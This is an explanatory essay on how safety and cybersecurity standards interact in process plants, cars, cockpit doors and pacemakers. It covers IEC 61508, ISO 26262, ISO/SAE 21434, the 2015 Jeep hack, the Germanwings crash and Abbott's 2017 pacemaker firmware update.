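Contradictions of this kind can kill people, as they have with locked cockpit doors. Patching is an everyday example in process plants. The security engineer wants to install the patch now, and the safety engineer wants to test it first. The vulnerability is real, but patches can make a control system work less well, as Walkington and Sugavanam note. If the two engineers never compare their analyses, the decision may fall to whoever manages the maintenance schedule.

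The IEC published TR 63069 four months after Ladkin's message. The report includes a clause on trade-off analysis, so it does not separate the two analyses completely. But a technical report is only guidance, so a company can ignore it without breaching either standard.

PAS 63325 went further, with its clause on conflict resolution, but the IEC withdrew it in January 2025, apparently without a successor. A document of its type needs only a simple majority to pass and lapses after four years at most unless the committee turns it into something more permanent. TR 63069 remains on sale in its 2019 edition. A stronger version may follow. In April 2025 the German standards body DIN began work on *Framework for safety and security*, a technical specification that would contain requirements as well as recommendations.

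Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. IEC's summary of the first part, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), limits the security requirements to hazard and risk analysis and refers readers to TR 63069 for coordination between safety and security.

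Ladkin (2022), in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, complained that the draft had "essentially completely left out" cybersecurity. That overstates the omission, since the hazard analysis must still consider attackers, but the new edition does little more than the 2010 one. In 2019 he had asked where engineers should compare their requirements, and a voluntary guide now gives a partial answer.

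Process plants are somewhat better off because the current IEC 61511 documents, published as IEC's *Functional safety* (2026), still contain the 2016 requirement for a security risk assessment. That assessment should find threats to the safety system, but it may not reveal when a security measure makes the system less safe.

### The case for keeping the work separate

There are good reasons for different people to do the two analyses. Walkington and Sugavanam point out that the hazards of a chemical process are mostly known, whereas threats and vulnerabilities change from day to day. Past data helps predict when a valve will fail but is a poor guide to what an attacker will do. If one document contained both analyses, any newly discovered vulnerability could reopen the approval of every shut-off valve in the plant.

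The standards change at different speeds too. About 17 years will have passed between the second and third editions of IEC 61508. The security series gets new parts more often, most recently IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2025), which covers internet-connected industrial devices.

Safety and security also require different skills. Ladkin, who does not support separating the two completely, wrote in 2022 that engineers who are not computer scientists know cybersecurity only superficially. He had heard a senior safety engineer at a very large company say that nothing effective could be done about Triton, a claim Ladkin considers plainly wrong. Giving the security analysis to an engineer who believes this would not improve it.

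But these are arguments for separate analyses, and Ladkin objects to analyses that nobody compares. The difference in pace is a reason for more contact, because a safety engineer who assumes that the countermeasures work has to be told when one stops working. Schneider Electric released a corrected version of its controller in June 2018, ten months after the second shutdown. In March 2022 the FBI was still warning that older, vulnerable versions were in use. Unless the plants using them had added other protection, their safety analyses depended on a condition that no longer held.

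Newer American guidance shows how the contact could work. Bassett (2025), in *Established Standards Help Secure the Functional Safety Lifecycle*, describes a 2024 technical report from the International Society of Automation, a professional body. She recommends a cybersecurity assessment alongside the functional safety assessment at set points:

- after the risk assessment and the choice of countermeasures
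- after detailed design
- after installation, before start-up
- after some experience of operation
- after modifications, and before the plant closes

This is a coordinated process, similar to the synchronisation points in Johnson's thesis. Engineers have also developed methods for analysing safety and security jointly, but a plant can schedule these paired assessments without those methods.

### Procedures that can merge

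Much of the work in both families of standards is ordinary management, and two companies have described which parts a business could do once for both. The companies sell services in this area, so they have an interest in making the job look manageable. Neither gives figures for the time saved or for any effect on safety.

exida, which certifies equipment to both IEC 61508 and IEC 62443, writes for manufacturers. It compares IEC 61508 with IEC 62443-4-1, the part of the security series on product development, and finds a large overlap. Both require manufacturers to track versions of a product, trace each requirement through to the finished design, document their design methods, review the results and support the product after sale. The same procedures can also cover staff competence, suppliers, changes, coding rules and final testing. Because IEC 61508 is more detailed, exida says, a process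 that complies with it will also meet the general lifecycle requirements of the security standard.

The merging mostly happens in the paperwork. A manufacturer can add security items to the checklist it uses to confirm that safety work is complete, without changing the procedure for using it. It can also add a section on layered defences to its template for design documents. Some work remains specific to security, such as protecting private cryptographic keys, managing security patches and writing threat models. Even there, exida sees some overlap, since a threat model should also satisfy the request for a security analysis in IEC 61508.

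ABB's Walkington and Sugavanam, writing for companies that run plants, divide the work into two clusters: management, verification and validation, which can form one combined process, and the technical work. To build the combined process, they suggest a team from both disciplines and a table that matches the company's existing procedures to the clauses of the standards. The team starts with ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for managing information security, then adds IEC 61511 and IEC 62443 and looks for gaps.

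Both accounts support a sensible division between shared administration and separate expertise. A company can use one procedure for approving changes and one register of who is qualified to do what, and most of the savings come from sharing this kind of administrative work. It will still need one person who can calculate how often a shut-off valve fails and another who can judge what a well-funded attacker might try.

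Shared paperwork could also help when safety and security conflict. When a patch arrives, the security engineer could write on a joint change form what may happen if the plant waits, and the safety engineer could add what may happen if the plant installs it immediately. That would put the two answers together, as Ladkin wanted. Neither exida nor ABB explains who decides if the engineers still disagree.

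## Cars: one braking fault rated by two standards

In process plants, engineers rate safety and security on scales that nobody can convert into each other. Carmakers also have two standards and two scales, but their security standard uses the safety standard's measure of injury severity. An engineer can therefore rate a single event under both standards and see where the ratings differ.

The example is unintended full braking by a car travelling at 120 km/h on a motorway with nothing in front of it. A faulty sensor in the automatic emergency brake might have caused it, or someone might have sent the braking command from outside the car, but the danger to the driver behind is the same.

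### The fault under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 is the functional safety standard for road vehicles, adapted from IEC 61508. It covers hazards caused by "malfunctioning behaviour" of a car's electrical and electronic systems, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018). Engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales.

| Score | Severity: worst likely injuries | Exposure: share of driving time spent in the situation | Controllability: people who could avoid the harm |
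|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Practically none | Nearly everyone, without effort |
| 1 | Light or moderate | Very low | 99% or more |
| 2 | Severe, survival probable | Less than 1% | 90% to 99% |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal | 1% to 10% | Less than 90% |
| 4 | – | More than 10% | – |

A lorry running into a car that has stopped suddenly can kill the people inside, so severity is 3. Exposure measures how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, not how often the fault occurs. Many drivers spend more than a tenth of their driving time on busy fast roads, so exposure is 4. Controllability covers everyone who might prevent the accident, including the driver behind, who has a second or two to react. If fewer than nine in ten would prevent it, controllability is 3.

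The three scores combine into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, which determines how strictly the company must apply the standard. ASIL D is the most stringent of the four levels and ASIL A the least (Mohan, 2018, *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms*). ISO 26262 sets out the combinations in a table, but adding the scores gives the same result if none is 0. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. Unintended full braking scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, so it gets ASIL D. An engineer who thought the driver behind was more likely to avoid a crash might score controllability at 2, which would give ASIL C.

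The calculation does not include the chance that the brakes will misbehave. The ASIL sets how small engineers must make that chance. For ASIL D, the usual target is less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours of operation, and the strictest rules for developing and checking software also apply.

### The attack under ISO/SAE 21434

ISO and the engineering society SAE International publish the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021). The analysis starts with a damage scenario, which the standard defines as an adverse consequence that involves a vehicle and affects a road user. In this case, the car brakes hard on the motorway and the vehicle behind hits it.

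Engineers rate the safety, financial, operational and privacy impacts separately as severe, major, moderate or negligible. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) notes that the safety criteria come from ISO 26262. Severity 3 in ISO 26262 corresponds to "severe", so the accident is rated equally severe under both standards.

Next, engineers look for attack paths, the sequences of deliberate actions that could cause the damage. They rate the feasibility of each path as high, medium, low or very low. One method assigns points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment that an attacker would need. More points mean a harder attack, so a path with 25 or more points is rated very low, 20 to 24 low, 14 to 19 medium and 13 or fewer high.

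Impact and feasibility together give a risk value from 1 to 5. Companies can choose their own way of combining them, but the standard offers this matrix as an example:

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Dantas, Nigam and Ruess (2020), in *Security Engineering for ISO 21434*, analyzed a milder case from a draft of the standard, in which an attacker interferes with a car's headlights. They rated the safety impact of losing the lights at night as major and the attack as highly feasible, for a risk of 4. When a driver can't switch the lights on in the morning, they rated the impact as moderate and the feasibility as medium, for a risk of 2.

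A company may skip the standard's detailed requirements for development and validation when a threat has a risk value of 1. For higher values, it must meet those requirements and decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

### Someone publishes an exploit

Suppose an attacker could reach the brakes through the car's mobile connection, but an expert would need up to six months to work out how. Then somebody publishes a working exploit. The points below come from the standard's example scales, but the attack descriptions are invented.

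| What the attacker needs | Before publication | Points | After publication | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to six months | 17 | Up to a week | 1 |
| Expertise | Expert | 6 | Proficient | 3 |
| Knowledge of the car | Restricted | 3 | Public | 0 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited | 0 | Unlimited | 0 |
| Equipment | Standard | 0 | Standard | 0 |
| **Total** | Very low feasibility | **26** | High feasibility | **4** |

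The risk value rises from 2 to 5. The ASIL is still D, because the crash would be just as severe, people spend the same amount of time on motorways, and the driver behind still has a second or two to react. The sensors are also no more likely to fail, so the safety engineers' calculation about faults is still correct, but the company now has an urgent security problem.

This result depends on the method. Dantas and colleagues list two others that the standard suggests, one of which rates feasibility only by the attacker's route into the car. That method rates an attack over a network as highly feasible from the start, so the risk would have been 5 before anybody wrote the exploit, and publication would not have changed it. The points method is therefore better at showing when a problem has become urgent, but a company has to keep the assessment up to date. *ACTISM* (2024) gives the typical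 life of a car's systems as 10 to 20 years or more, long enough for attackers to find methods that the original assessment did not cover.

The standards also differ in how they treat rare situations. A fault might be deadly only if the car is in the middle of a level crossing. A company might score its severity at 3, exposure at 1 and controllability at 3, for a total of 7 and an ASIL of A. The low exposure score suits a random fault but not an attacker, who can choose when to strike. In an example from the University of York, an attacker could use falsified data to set off a vehicle's emergency brake "at opportune moments", such as in the centre of a junction. ISO/SAE 21434 has no exposure score, so the same event at the level crossing could have a risk value of 5.

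### What a single score would hide

Piatek (2025) proposes a Weighted Safety Score that combines hazards and threats, with different weights for different parts of the car industry. He argues that it gives a complete view of a system's risks and supports better decisions. A company has to divide one budget between fixing faults and stopping attacks, and a combined score makes it easier to rank the options.

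Averaging the safety and security ratings can hide what kind of protection an event needs. Both ratings can be put on a scale from 0 to 100, with ASIL A, B, C and D counting as 25, 50, 75 and 100, and risk values 1 to 5 counting as 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. Before publication, the braking event scores 100 for safety and 25 for security, an average of 62.5. The level-crossing event, with ASIL A and a risk value of 5, scores 25 and 100, which gives the same average. But the braking event needs extremely reliable hardware, while the level-crossing event needs protection against an attack that is already easy.

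Taking the higher of the two ratings is no better. The braking event would score 100 both before and after the exploit, even though the exploit would be the most important security news of the year. Piatek's weights would produce different numbers, but any formula that combines two ratings into one will give some very different problems the same score. A company can avoid this by keeping both ratings beside the combined score, but it then still needs people who can maintain each rating.

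A combined score also has the problem that Triton exposed in process plants, where failure rates did not help predict attacks. *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess, 2018) lists a calculation that covers both failures and attacks among the field's unsolved problems. ISO/SAE 21434 avoids this problem by rating how easy an attack would be, without estimating how often anyone will try it.

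Similarly, publishing a jailbreak for an AI system makes harmful answers easier to obtain but doesn't change how harmful each answer is.

### The Jeep recall

Dantas and colleagues note that until cars had mobile connections, attackers generally had to be physically close to them. In July 2015 two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, took control of a Jeep Cherokee from a house several miles away while a journalist from the magazine Wired was driving it at 70 miles an hour near St Louis. The journalist had agreed to the experiment, but not to its details. The researchers disabled his accelerator on the motorway and, in a later test in a car park, his brakes.

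The researchers estimated that as many as 471,000 vehicles on the road had the vulnerable system. Three days after Wired published the story, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States to update their software. The company said it had found no defect and knew of no injuries.

The company's position was reasonable under the traditional meaning of a defect. No part had worn out, and the brakes carried out the commands they received. An engineer applying ISO 26262 would have given the brakes the same ASIL before and after the article. The recall was urgent because the attack was easy, and the first edition of ISO 26262, from 2011, did not rate ease of attack.

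An engineer using today's points method should have raised the feasibility rating after Miller and Valasek's first report, without waiting for the press. The two had been sharing their findings with the company for almost nine months when the article appeared, and the company had released an update a few days earlier. But owners had to install the update themselves or visit a dealer, and few can have known that they needed it.

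### Two standards and a duty to communicate

The industry wrote a second standard for cybersecurity instead of adding a security chapter to ISO 26262. SAE issued a cybersecurity guidebook in January 2016, and ISO and SAE began work on a joint standard the same year. That standard, ISO/SAE 21434, replaced the guidebook in August 2021. By then, the second edition of ISO 26262 had added references to cybersecurity and a guidance-only annex on how safety and cybersecurity might interact, listed in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 2* (2018).

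Both standards require the disciplines to communicate. Under ISO/SAE 21434, a company must identify the disciplines that interact with cybersecurity, set up communication channels between them and coordinate the exchange of relevant information. A note names functional safety as one of these disciplines. Examples of information to exchange include hazards and threat scenarios, safety and cybersecurity goals, and cybersecurity requirements that conflict with safety requirements.

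This is a loosely coordinated process. The requirement for channels is binding, but the list of what to send through them only gives examples. Unlike the American guidance for process plants, it does not fix the points in a project at which the teams must meet. It also does not specify who decides when two requirements conflict. A company could satisfy an auditor by holding monthly meetings, even if the teams never discussed the brakes.

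The exchange can also save the security engineers work. Nigam and colleagues point out that a list of hazards shows the engineers which attacks could kill someone and so deserve attention first. *SaSeVAL* (2021) turns this into a testing method. Engineers start from the car's safety goals, choose attacks that might violate them, and check that the car's defences respond so that every goal is still met.

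Another limit of ISO/SAE 21434 is that it covers only the vehicle. Engineers may take outside systems such as the manufacturer's servers into account, but the standard does not cover them. This limit would have mattered in 2015, because part of the Jeep repair was made outside the car, when the mobile operator Sprint blocked the connection that the researchers had used.

### What UN Regulation 155 added

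ISO and SAE standards are voluntary, but UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a legal condition for selling cars in the countries that apply it. A United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the regulation in June 2020. The European Union has applied it to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. The United States has not adopted it.

A manufacturer needs two approvals. The first is a certificate, valid for up to three years, that the company has a working system for managing cybersecurity. The second is an approval for each type of vehicle, which requires the manufacturer to show that it has assessed and dealt with the risks. The regulation's list of threats includes attacks on the servers that support vehicles on the road, so its scope is wider than that of ISO/SAE 21434.

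After the sale, manufacturers must continue to watch for attacks and new vulnerabilities, check whether their protections still work, and report to the authorities at least once a year. In the braking example, a company that left the risk value at 2 after the exploit appeared would now have a legal problem as well as a technical one. Porsche stopped selling the petrol version of its Macan in the EU in 2024 because updating the old design to comply with these rules would have cost too much.

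The regulation keeps safety and security separate. Carmakers still use one set of rules to show that their brakes are reliable and another to show that the brakes are secure. Companies must work out for themselves how to reconcile the two.

### SAHARA

A communication channel is more useful if engineers have a rule for what to send through it. A few months before the Jeep experiment, *SAHARA* (Macher, Sporer and colleagues, 2015) presented one such rule in a security-aware version of the car hazard analysis. The team came from Graz University of Technology and the engineering company AVL.

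*Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods* (2017) sets out the steps. Engineers first carry out the ordinary ISO 26262 analysis and assign the ASILs. They then look for threats with STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft that covers six kinds of attack, such as tampering with data and pretending to be someone else. They score each threat on three scales:

- the resources an attacker needs, from 0 for everyday objects to 3 for advanced tools
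- the know-how an attacker needs, from 0 for none to 2 for detailed knowledge of the system
- the criticality of the threat, from 0 for no effect to 3 for danger to life

The scores combine into a security level from 0 to 4. Apart from a few exceptions at the ends of the scales, the level equals criticality plus two, minus resources and know-how. Before publication, the attack on the brakes might need resources of 2 and know-how of 2. With a criticality of 3, the security level is 3 + 2 − 2 − 2 = 1. After publication, an attacker would need an ordinary laptop (1) but no special knowledge (0), so the level rises to 3 + 2 − 1 − 0 = 4.

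Under SAHARA, safety engineers receive every threat with a criticality above 2, whatever its security level. They therefore see the attack on the brakes while it is still very difficult, which gives them time to think about it before anyone publishes an exploit. This is the method's best feature, and it works because SAHARA keeps criticality separate from ease of attack.

The threshold can keep dangerous threats from reaching the safety engineers. An attack that disables a warning light might get a criticality of 2, too low to be passed on to them, because a missing light by itself hurts nobody. But if the light warns of failing brakes, the attack and an ordinary brake fault could together cause a death. The scoring is also coarser than that of ISO/SAE 21434, since it leaves out how much time and opportunity an attacker needs.

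*strideSEA* (2025) criticises SAHARA because it applies only to cars, judges impact qualitatively and recommends no protective measures. The restriction to cars hardly matters to a carmaker. The lack of recommended measures is more serious, because an engineer who learns that a threat is rated level 4 still has to find a remedy elsewhere.

Engineers at Bosch proposed a more direct link, in which the security team derives its threats from the finished hazard analysis. *Automating Vehicle SOA Threat Analysis using a Model-Based Methodology* (2022) builds on their proposal. This approach saves work and focuses on attacks that could injure people, but a security team that looked only at known hazards would miss the theft of a driver's location history. Other methods, such as STPA-Sec and trees that combine faults with attacks, analyse safety and security together.

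### Experience in companies and the next editions

The two standards also require two assurance cases, a safety case under ISO 26262 and a cybersecurity case under ISO/SAE 21434. Mohamad (2021), in *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems*, studied what companies want from cybersecurity cases, using a workshop, a survey and interviews with industrial partners. He worked with Volvo and Volvo Cars, so the results may not hold for smaller suppliers or other countries.

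The participants' needs led to 13 uses for a cybersecurity case, which span a car's whole life and involve many different jobs. Mohamad reviewed the research literature and found many methods for writing such cases, but none that took account of the constraints carmakers work under. He thinks companies could borrow from safety engineers, who have long written similar documents, but advises caution because the two fields differ. This supports keeping the processes apart only indirectly, because he studied the documents, not how well the two teams work together.

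Neither standard is about to absorb the other. ISO is preparing a third edition of ISO 26262. A 12-week vote on several drafts, including *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), began on 14 October 2026. Part 8's scope still covers only hazards from malfunctioning behaviour. The part containing the hazard analysis will be retitled "Product development at the item level", according to DIN's *Road vehicles*.

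The second edition of ISO/SAE 21434 is further off. Krzeszewski (2025), in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, expected work to start in 2026 and take more than three years, with no change in scope or structure. After collecting comments from industry, the working group plans to add guidance and examples, including some for suppliers who must assess a part without knowing which car it will go in. Systems outside the car will remain out of scope.

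A smaller project may change daily work more. ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles* (2026), a draft specification dated July, covers two additional security ratings. One is the cybersecurity assurance level, which sets how thoroughly engineers must do their security work. This level depends on the impact of an attack and the attacker's route into the car, as Wooderson (2025) explains in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*. The other rating, targeted attack feasibility, is how difficult an attack should be once the protections are in place.

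In the braking example, a published exploit would change neither of these new ratings. The impact, the route and the target would stay the same. Only the current feasibility would change, and the gap between it and the target would show how much protection the car had lost. Security engineers will then have a stable rating to guide development, as safety engineers do, and another that changes as exploits are published.

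## Cockpit doors and pacemakers: when protecting against one risk raises the other

ISO/SAE 21434 directs carmakers to share conflicting requirements but doesn't specify who decides between them. That decision can be very hard. After 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors designed to keep hijackers out, and in 2015 a captain who was trying to save his aircraft couldn't get through one of them. In 2017, Abbott offered a security update for its pacemakers. There were no known attacks using the weaknesses it fixed, but installing it in every patient would probably have disabled a few pacemakers.

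### The cockpit door

Cockpit door locks have existed since the 1980s, but strict procedures for using them became standard only after the September 2001 attacks, according to The Express Tribune's *Germanwings crash* (2015). Airlines then fitted armoured doors and kept them locked in flight.

Popular Science's *How An Airbus Cockpit Locking Mechanism Works* describes the cockpit door lock on Airbus planes. To enter, a flight attendant calls the cockpit, and a pilot flips a switch to unlock the door. If nobody answers, perhaps because both pilots have passed out, the attendant can type an emergency code on a keypad. The pilots get a warning, and the door unlocks after about 30 seconds unless someone inside overrides the code. The delay lets the pilots keep the door shut if a hijacker has forced the crew to reveal the code.

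The lock therefore deals with hijackers outside the door and with unconscious pilots behind it. In both situations, it relies on any conscious pilot wanting to land safely.

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525, Andreas Lubitz, did not let the captain back into the cockpit. *D-AIPX Final Report Presentation* (2016), from the French accident investigation agency, the BEA, gives the timings. Lubitz set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet 29 seconds after the captain left. About four minutes after the captain left, the buzzer sounded to request entry. A minute later someone began knocking, and the knocking lasted three and a half minutes. The plane hit a mountainside in the French Alps about six and a half minutes after the buzzer, killing all 150 people on board.

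Lubitz kept the cockpit door locked throughout. BEA concluded that nobody could have entered before the impact, because security requirements had led to doors that resist forced entry. The door kept the captain out just as it would have kept out a hijacker, and it gave Lubitz several minutes without interference that he would not have had with a weaker door.

#### What regulators changed

Three days after the crash, EASA (2015), the EU's aviation safety agency, recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times or take equivalent measures. US airlines already kept two people there. A flight attendant who sits in for an absent pilot can open the door if the remaining pilot collapses, and can at least try to open it if the remaining pilot is dangerous.

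EASA did not change the lock. According to FlightGlobal, its task force saw no need for further immediate action on the doors because the two-person recommendation could reduce the risk of someone misusing the lock. It expected more benefit from better medical assessment of pilots. Keeping the lock as it is makes sense, because if the emergency code always opened the door, a hijacker could threaten a flight attendant until she typed it. Final control of the door must go either to the people inside the cockpit, which helps a malicious pilot, or to the people outside, which helps a hijacker.

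The two-person rule also creates a security risk because it lets more people into the cockpit. EASA asked airlines to assess any risks the rule added, and some airlines screened cabin crew more thoroughly or excluded temporary staff from the task. The agency knew of no incident of cabin crew abusing this access. But the European pilots' association, ECA (2016), complained that the rule was not based on a structured assessment of threats and risks, and that the crash was an extremely rare event.

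In spring 2016, EASA (2016) surveyed opinion on how the recommendation was working. That July it revised the recommendation to let each airline assess the risks and decide for itself. The aviation information service OPSGROUP (2016) called the new guidance "kind of loose". German airlines dropped the two-person rule in 2017.

EASA (2026) revised its advice again on 18 May 2026. It once more prefers having two people in the cockpit, though this is still only a recommendation. Its reason is now that a pilot might become incapacitated while alone, which is an ordinary safety concern. It lists the Namibian report on a 2013 crash among its documents. In that crash, the captain of a Mozambican airliner locked out his co-pilot and flew the plane into the ground, killing 33 people, so the danger was already known when Lubitz locked his door.

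It is hard to say whether the reinforced door has prevented more deaths than it has caused. The deaths in the Alps and in Namibia are easy to count, but nobody knows how many hijackers the door has deterred.

### The pacemaker update

A pacemaker sends electrical pulses to a heart that beats too slowly. Many of the models Abbott acquired with St. Jude Medical also have a radio link to a transmitter in the patient's home, so doctors can check the device remotely. Leslie Saxon, a cardiologist who chairs Abbott's medical advisory board on cybersecurity, cites studies in which remote monitoring reduced deaths and hospital stays (Saxon, in *Cybersecurity safety communications for implantable cardiac devices*).

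In August 2016 an investment firm that was betting against St. Jude's shares published claims that attackers could get in through the pacemakers' radio link. CISA's US government advisory, *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), confirms that a highly skilled attacker nearby could bypass the check on who is sending commands and change the pacemaker's settings, or could keep waking its radio until the battery ran down.

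The company fixed the home transmitters remotely in January 2017. The pacemakers needed new firmware (the software built into the device), which a doctor had to install in person. The doctor held a wand over the patient's chest for about three minutes while the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at a fixed 67 beats per minute.

The problem affected 465,000 devices in the United States, according to a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) notice reprinted as CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears*. The malfunction rates below come from earlier firmware updates and appear in both that notice and Abbott's letter to doctors, *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2017). The last column multiplies each rate by 465,000.

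| Malfunction | Rate | Expected cases if every device got the update |
|---|---|---|
| The old firmware reloads after an incomplete update | 0.161% | 749 |
| The pacemaker loses its settings | 0.023% | 107 |
| The pacemaker stops working completely | 0.003% | 14 |

So updating everyone would be expected to disable about 14 pacemakers. This would not necessarily cause 14 deaths, because many patients can manage for a while without pacing. For those who cannot, Abbott advised doctors to do the update where they had temporary pacing equipment and could replace the device.

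No attacks on patients were known at the time, and none has been reported since. Vidya Menon's *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* (2026) reviewed all 18 of the FDA's cybersecurity communications from 2013 to January 2025 and found no reported injuries or deaths.

#### How likely an attack would have to be

Let *p* be the chance that an attacker will disable a particular patient's pacemaker at some point in its remaining life if the patient does not get the update. Let *e* be the share of such attacks that the update would prevent, *A* the average harm from an attack and *M* the average harm from a pacemaker that fails during the update. Counting only complete failures, the update is worthwhile if:

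*p* × *e* × *A* > 0.00003 × *M*

If the update stops every attack and both kinds of failure are equally harmful, *p* must be greater than 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000. That is 14 attacks among the 465,000 patients.

But an attack would probably do more harm than a failure during an update, because a doctor is present for the update, while an attack could happen on a train. If an attack did ten times as much harm, the threshold would fall to about 1 in 330,000, or one or two attacks in total. If the update stopped only half of all attacks, the threshold would double.

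Doctors and regulators disagreed about which side of the threshold patients were on, as Fox Business' *Hacking Is a Risk for Pacemakers. So Is the Fix* reported in October 2017. Steven Zweibel of Hartford Hospital, which did not recommend the update, put a patient's chance of being attacked at "one-in-a-billion". If he was right, the update would disable about 30,000 times as many pacemakers as it saved from attack. Suzanne Schwartz of the FDA gave no probability, but she called the risk from the vulnerabilities "unacceptable" and warned doctors not to assume it was too small to matter. In *Striking the right balance when addressing cybersecurity vulnerabilities*, Maisel, Paulsen and colleagues, who also worked at the FDA, wrote in 2018 that cybersecurity risks cannot be quantified in the same way as clinical ones.

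Experience up to 2017 gave some support to the doctors who wanted to wait. If patients had already faced a risk of 1 in 33,000, about 14 attacks should have taken place, but none were reported. But most connected medical devices keep no log of their activity, according to *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* (Woods, Coravos and Corman, 2019), so an attack could have passed for an ordinary malfunction. Publicity about the weakness might also prompt future attacks.

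The probability of an attack also varies between patients. In 2007, doctors switched off the wireless functions of Vice President Dick Cheney's heart device because they feared an attack. An assassin is much more likely to target a vice president than a retired communications worker, but the firmware is no more likely to fail in the vice president's device.

#### What happened to the patients

In *Rates of Adoption and Outcomes after Firmware Updates*, Saxon, Varma and colleagues (2020) studied the pacemaker update together with a similar one for implanted defibrillators, which shock the heart when it beats dangerously fast. Qian, Channels and colleagues report in *Radiofrequency remote monitor software patch update without cybersecurity implantable cardioverter-defibrillator firmware update* that this study found the new firmware on only 24% of active devices. Patients who depended on their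 pacemakers were less likely to have had the update.

Worldwide, doctors had to replace 9 of 220,500 updated pacemakers and 8 of 196,800 updated defibrillators, about 1 in 24,500 in each case. The warning to patients had predicted that 0.003% of pacemakers would fail completely, which would have been six or seven devices. The nine pacemakers that doctors replaced had become stuck in backup mode, which is less serious because the device still paces the heart. The warning was therefore about right on the number of failures but somewhat overstated their severity.

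Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019) used a broader count and reported complications of any kind in 0.050% of pacemaker updates. Across both kinds of device, most complications were discomfort from the fixed rhythm. Both sets of figures come from people with ties to Abbott, the manufacturer, whose advisory board Saxon chairs.

The study treated deferring the update as justifiable because nobody had reported an attack. But patients who deferred it faced a risk that the original comparison had left out. Qian and colleagues, one of whom worked for Abbott, describe a 56-year-old woman whose defibrillator shocked her twice while she was at home feeling well. Her home transmitter had received the 2017 security patch, but her defibrillator still had the old firmware. When the transmitter connected and disconnected several times in quick succession, the old firmware treated this as a possible attack,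 and the defibrillator went into backup mode.

In backup mode, the device responds to any heart rate above 146 beats per minute. The woman's doctors had set hers to respond at 160, and she had a history of a fast but not immediately dangerous rhythm. The doctors think this rhythm triggered the shocks but can't be sure, because the device does not record heart rhythms in that mode.

Similar false alarms had put about 0.30% of some 83,000 monitored defibrillators, or roughly 250 devices, into backup mode. None of them had the new firmware. The figure doesn't belong in the calculation above because these were defibrillators, not pacemakers. Even so, a security measure could still harm a patient who refused the update because of its risks.

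### Five conflicts between safety and security

*Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, by Catherine Menon and Stilianos Vidalis of the University of Hertfordshire, lists 20 areas where the two disciplines tend to conflict. Engineers can use the list to check for conflicts, though a particular system may have none of them. Five of the areas help to explain the door and the pacemaker.

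| Area | Safety engineers tend to want | Security engineers tend to want |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | New tests after every change | Patches as soon as threats appear |
| Spare systems | Several different systems that can do the same job | Fewer components and suppliers for an attacker to target |
| Emergencies | A gradual loss of functions, with the vital ones last | The option to shut down and restore a clean copy |
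| Information | Open reports of accidents and near misses | Limits on what attackers can learn |
| Risk estimates | Separate estimates of likelihood and consequence | Estimates that allow for attackers' interest in the consequence |

Process plants face a conflict between safety and security whenever a patch arrives for a safety controller. Menon and Vidalis point out that the problem starts before a product is finished. Safety engineers want to change their development tools as little as possible so that earlier checks remain valid. But if attackers know that a company won't patch those tools during a project lasting several years, they have plenty of time to find a way in.

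**Spare systems.** An airliner has two pilots partly so that one can land it if the other falls ill, but Lubitz defeated this protection by waiting until the captain had left the cockpit. Using spare components from different makers also adds suppliers, any of which might deliver a component that an attacker has tampered with. If each of five suppliers has a 2% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is almost 10%.

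An organisation under attack can turn off the affected computer and restore a backup, but nobody can do that to a pacemaker while a patient depends on it. The defibrillator's old firmware responded to a suspected attack by putting the whole device into backup mode, which kept the patient alive but replaced the settings her doctors had chosen. The new firmware turns off only the radio until a doctor has checked the device. This is better for both security and safety because it blocks the attacker's route and leaves the treatment unchanged.

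The BEA's final report on Germanwings explains how the cockpit door lock works, which is useful to airlines but might also interest a hijacker. The investment firm published its claims about St. Jude's devices in August 2016, and the FDA issued its first safety communication in January 2017, on the day the transmitter patch came out. For more than four months, patients had the firm's allegations and no official advice, but earlier confirmation might have helped attackers before there was a fix.

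Engineers often calculate risk by multiplying the likelihood of a failure by its consequence. If an accidental fault would do ten times the damage, the risk is ten times as high, because the potential damage doesn't affect how quickly a part wears out. But it may make an attacker try harder. A cockpit is an attractive target because someone who seizes it can do great damage, which is also why its door needs to be strong. If a tenfold increase in the damage also makes an attack twice as likely, the risk is twenty times as high.

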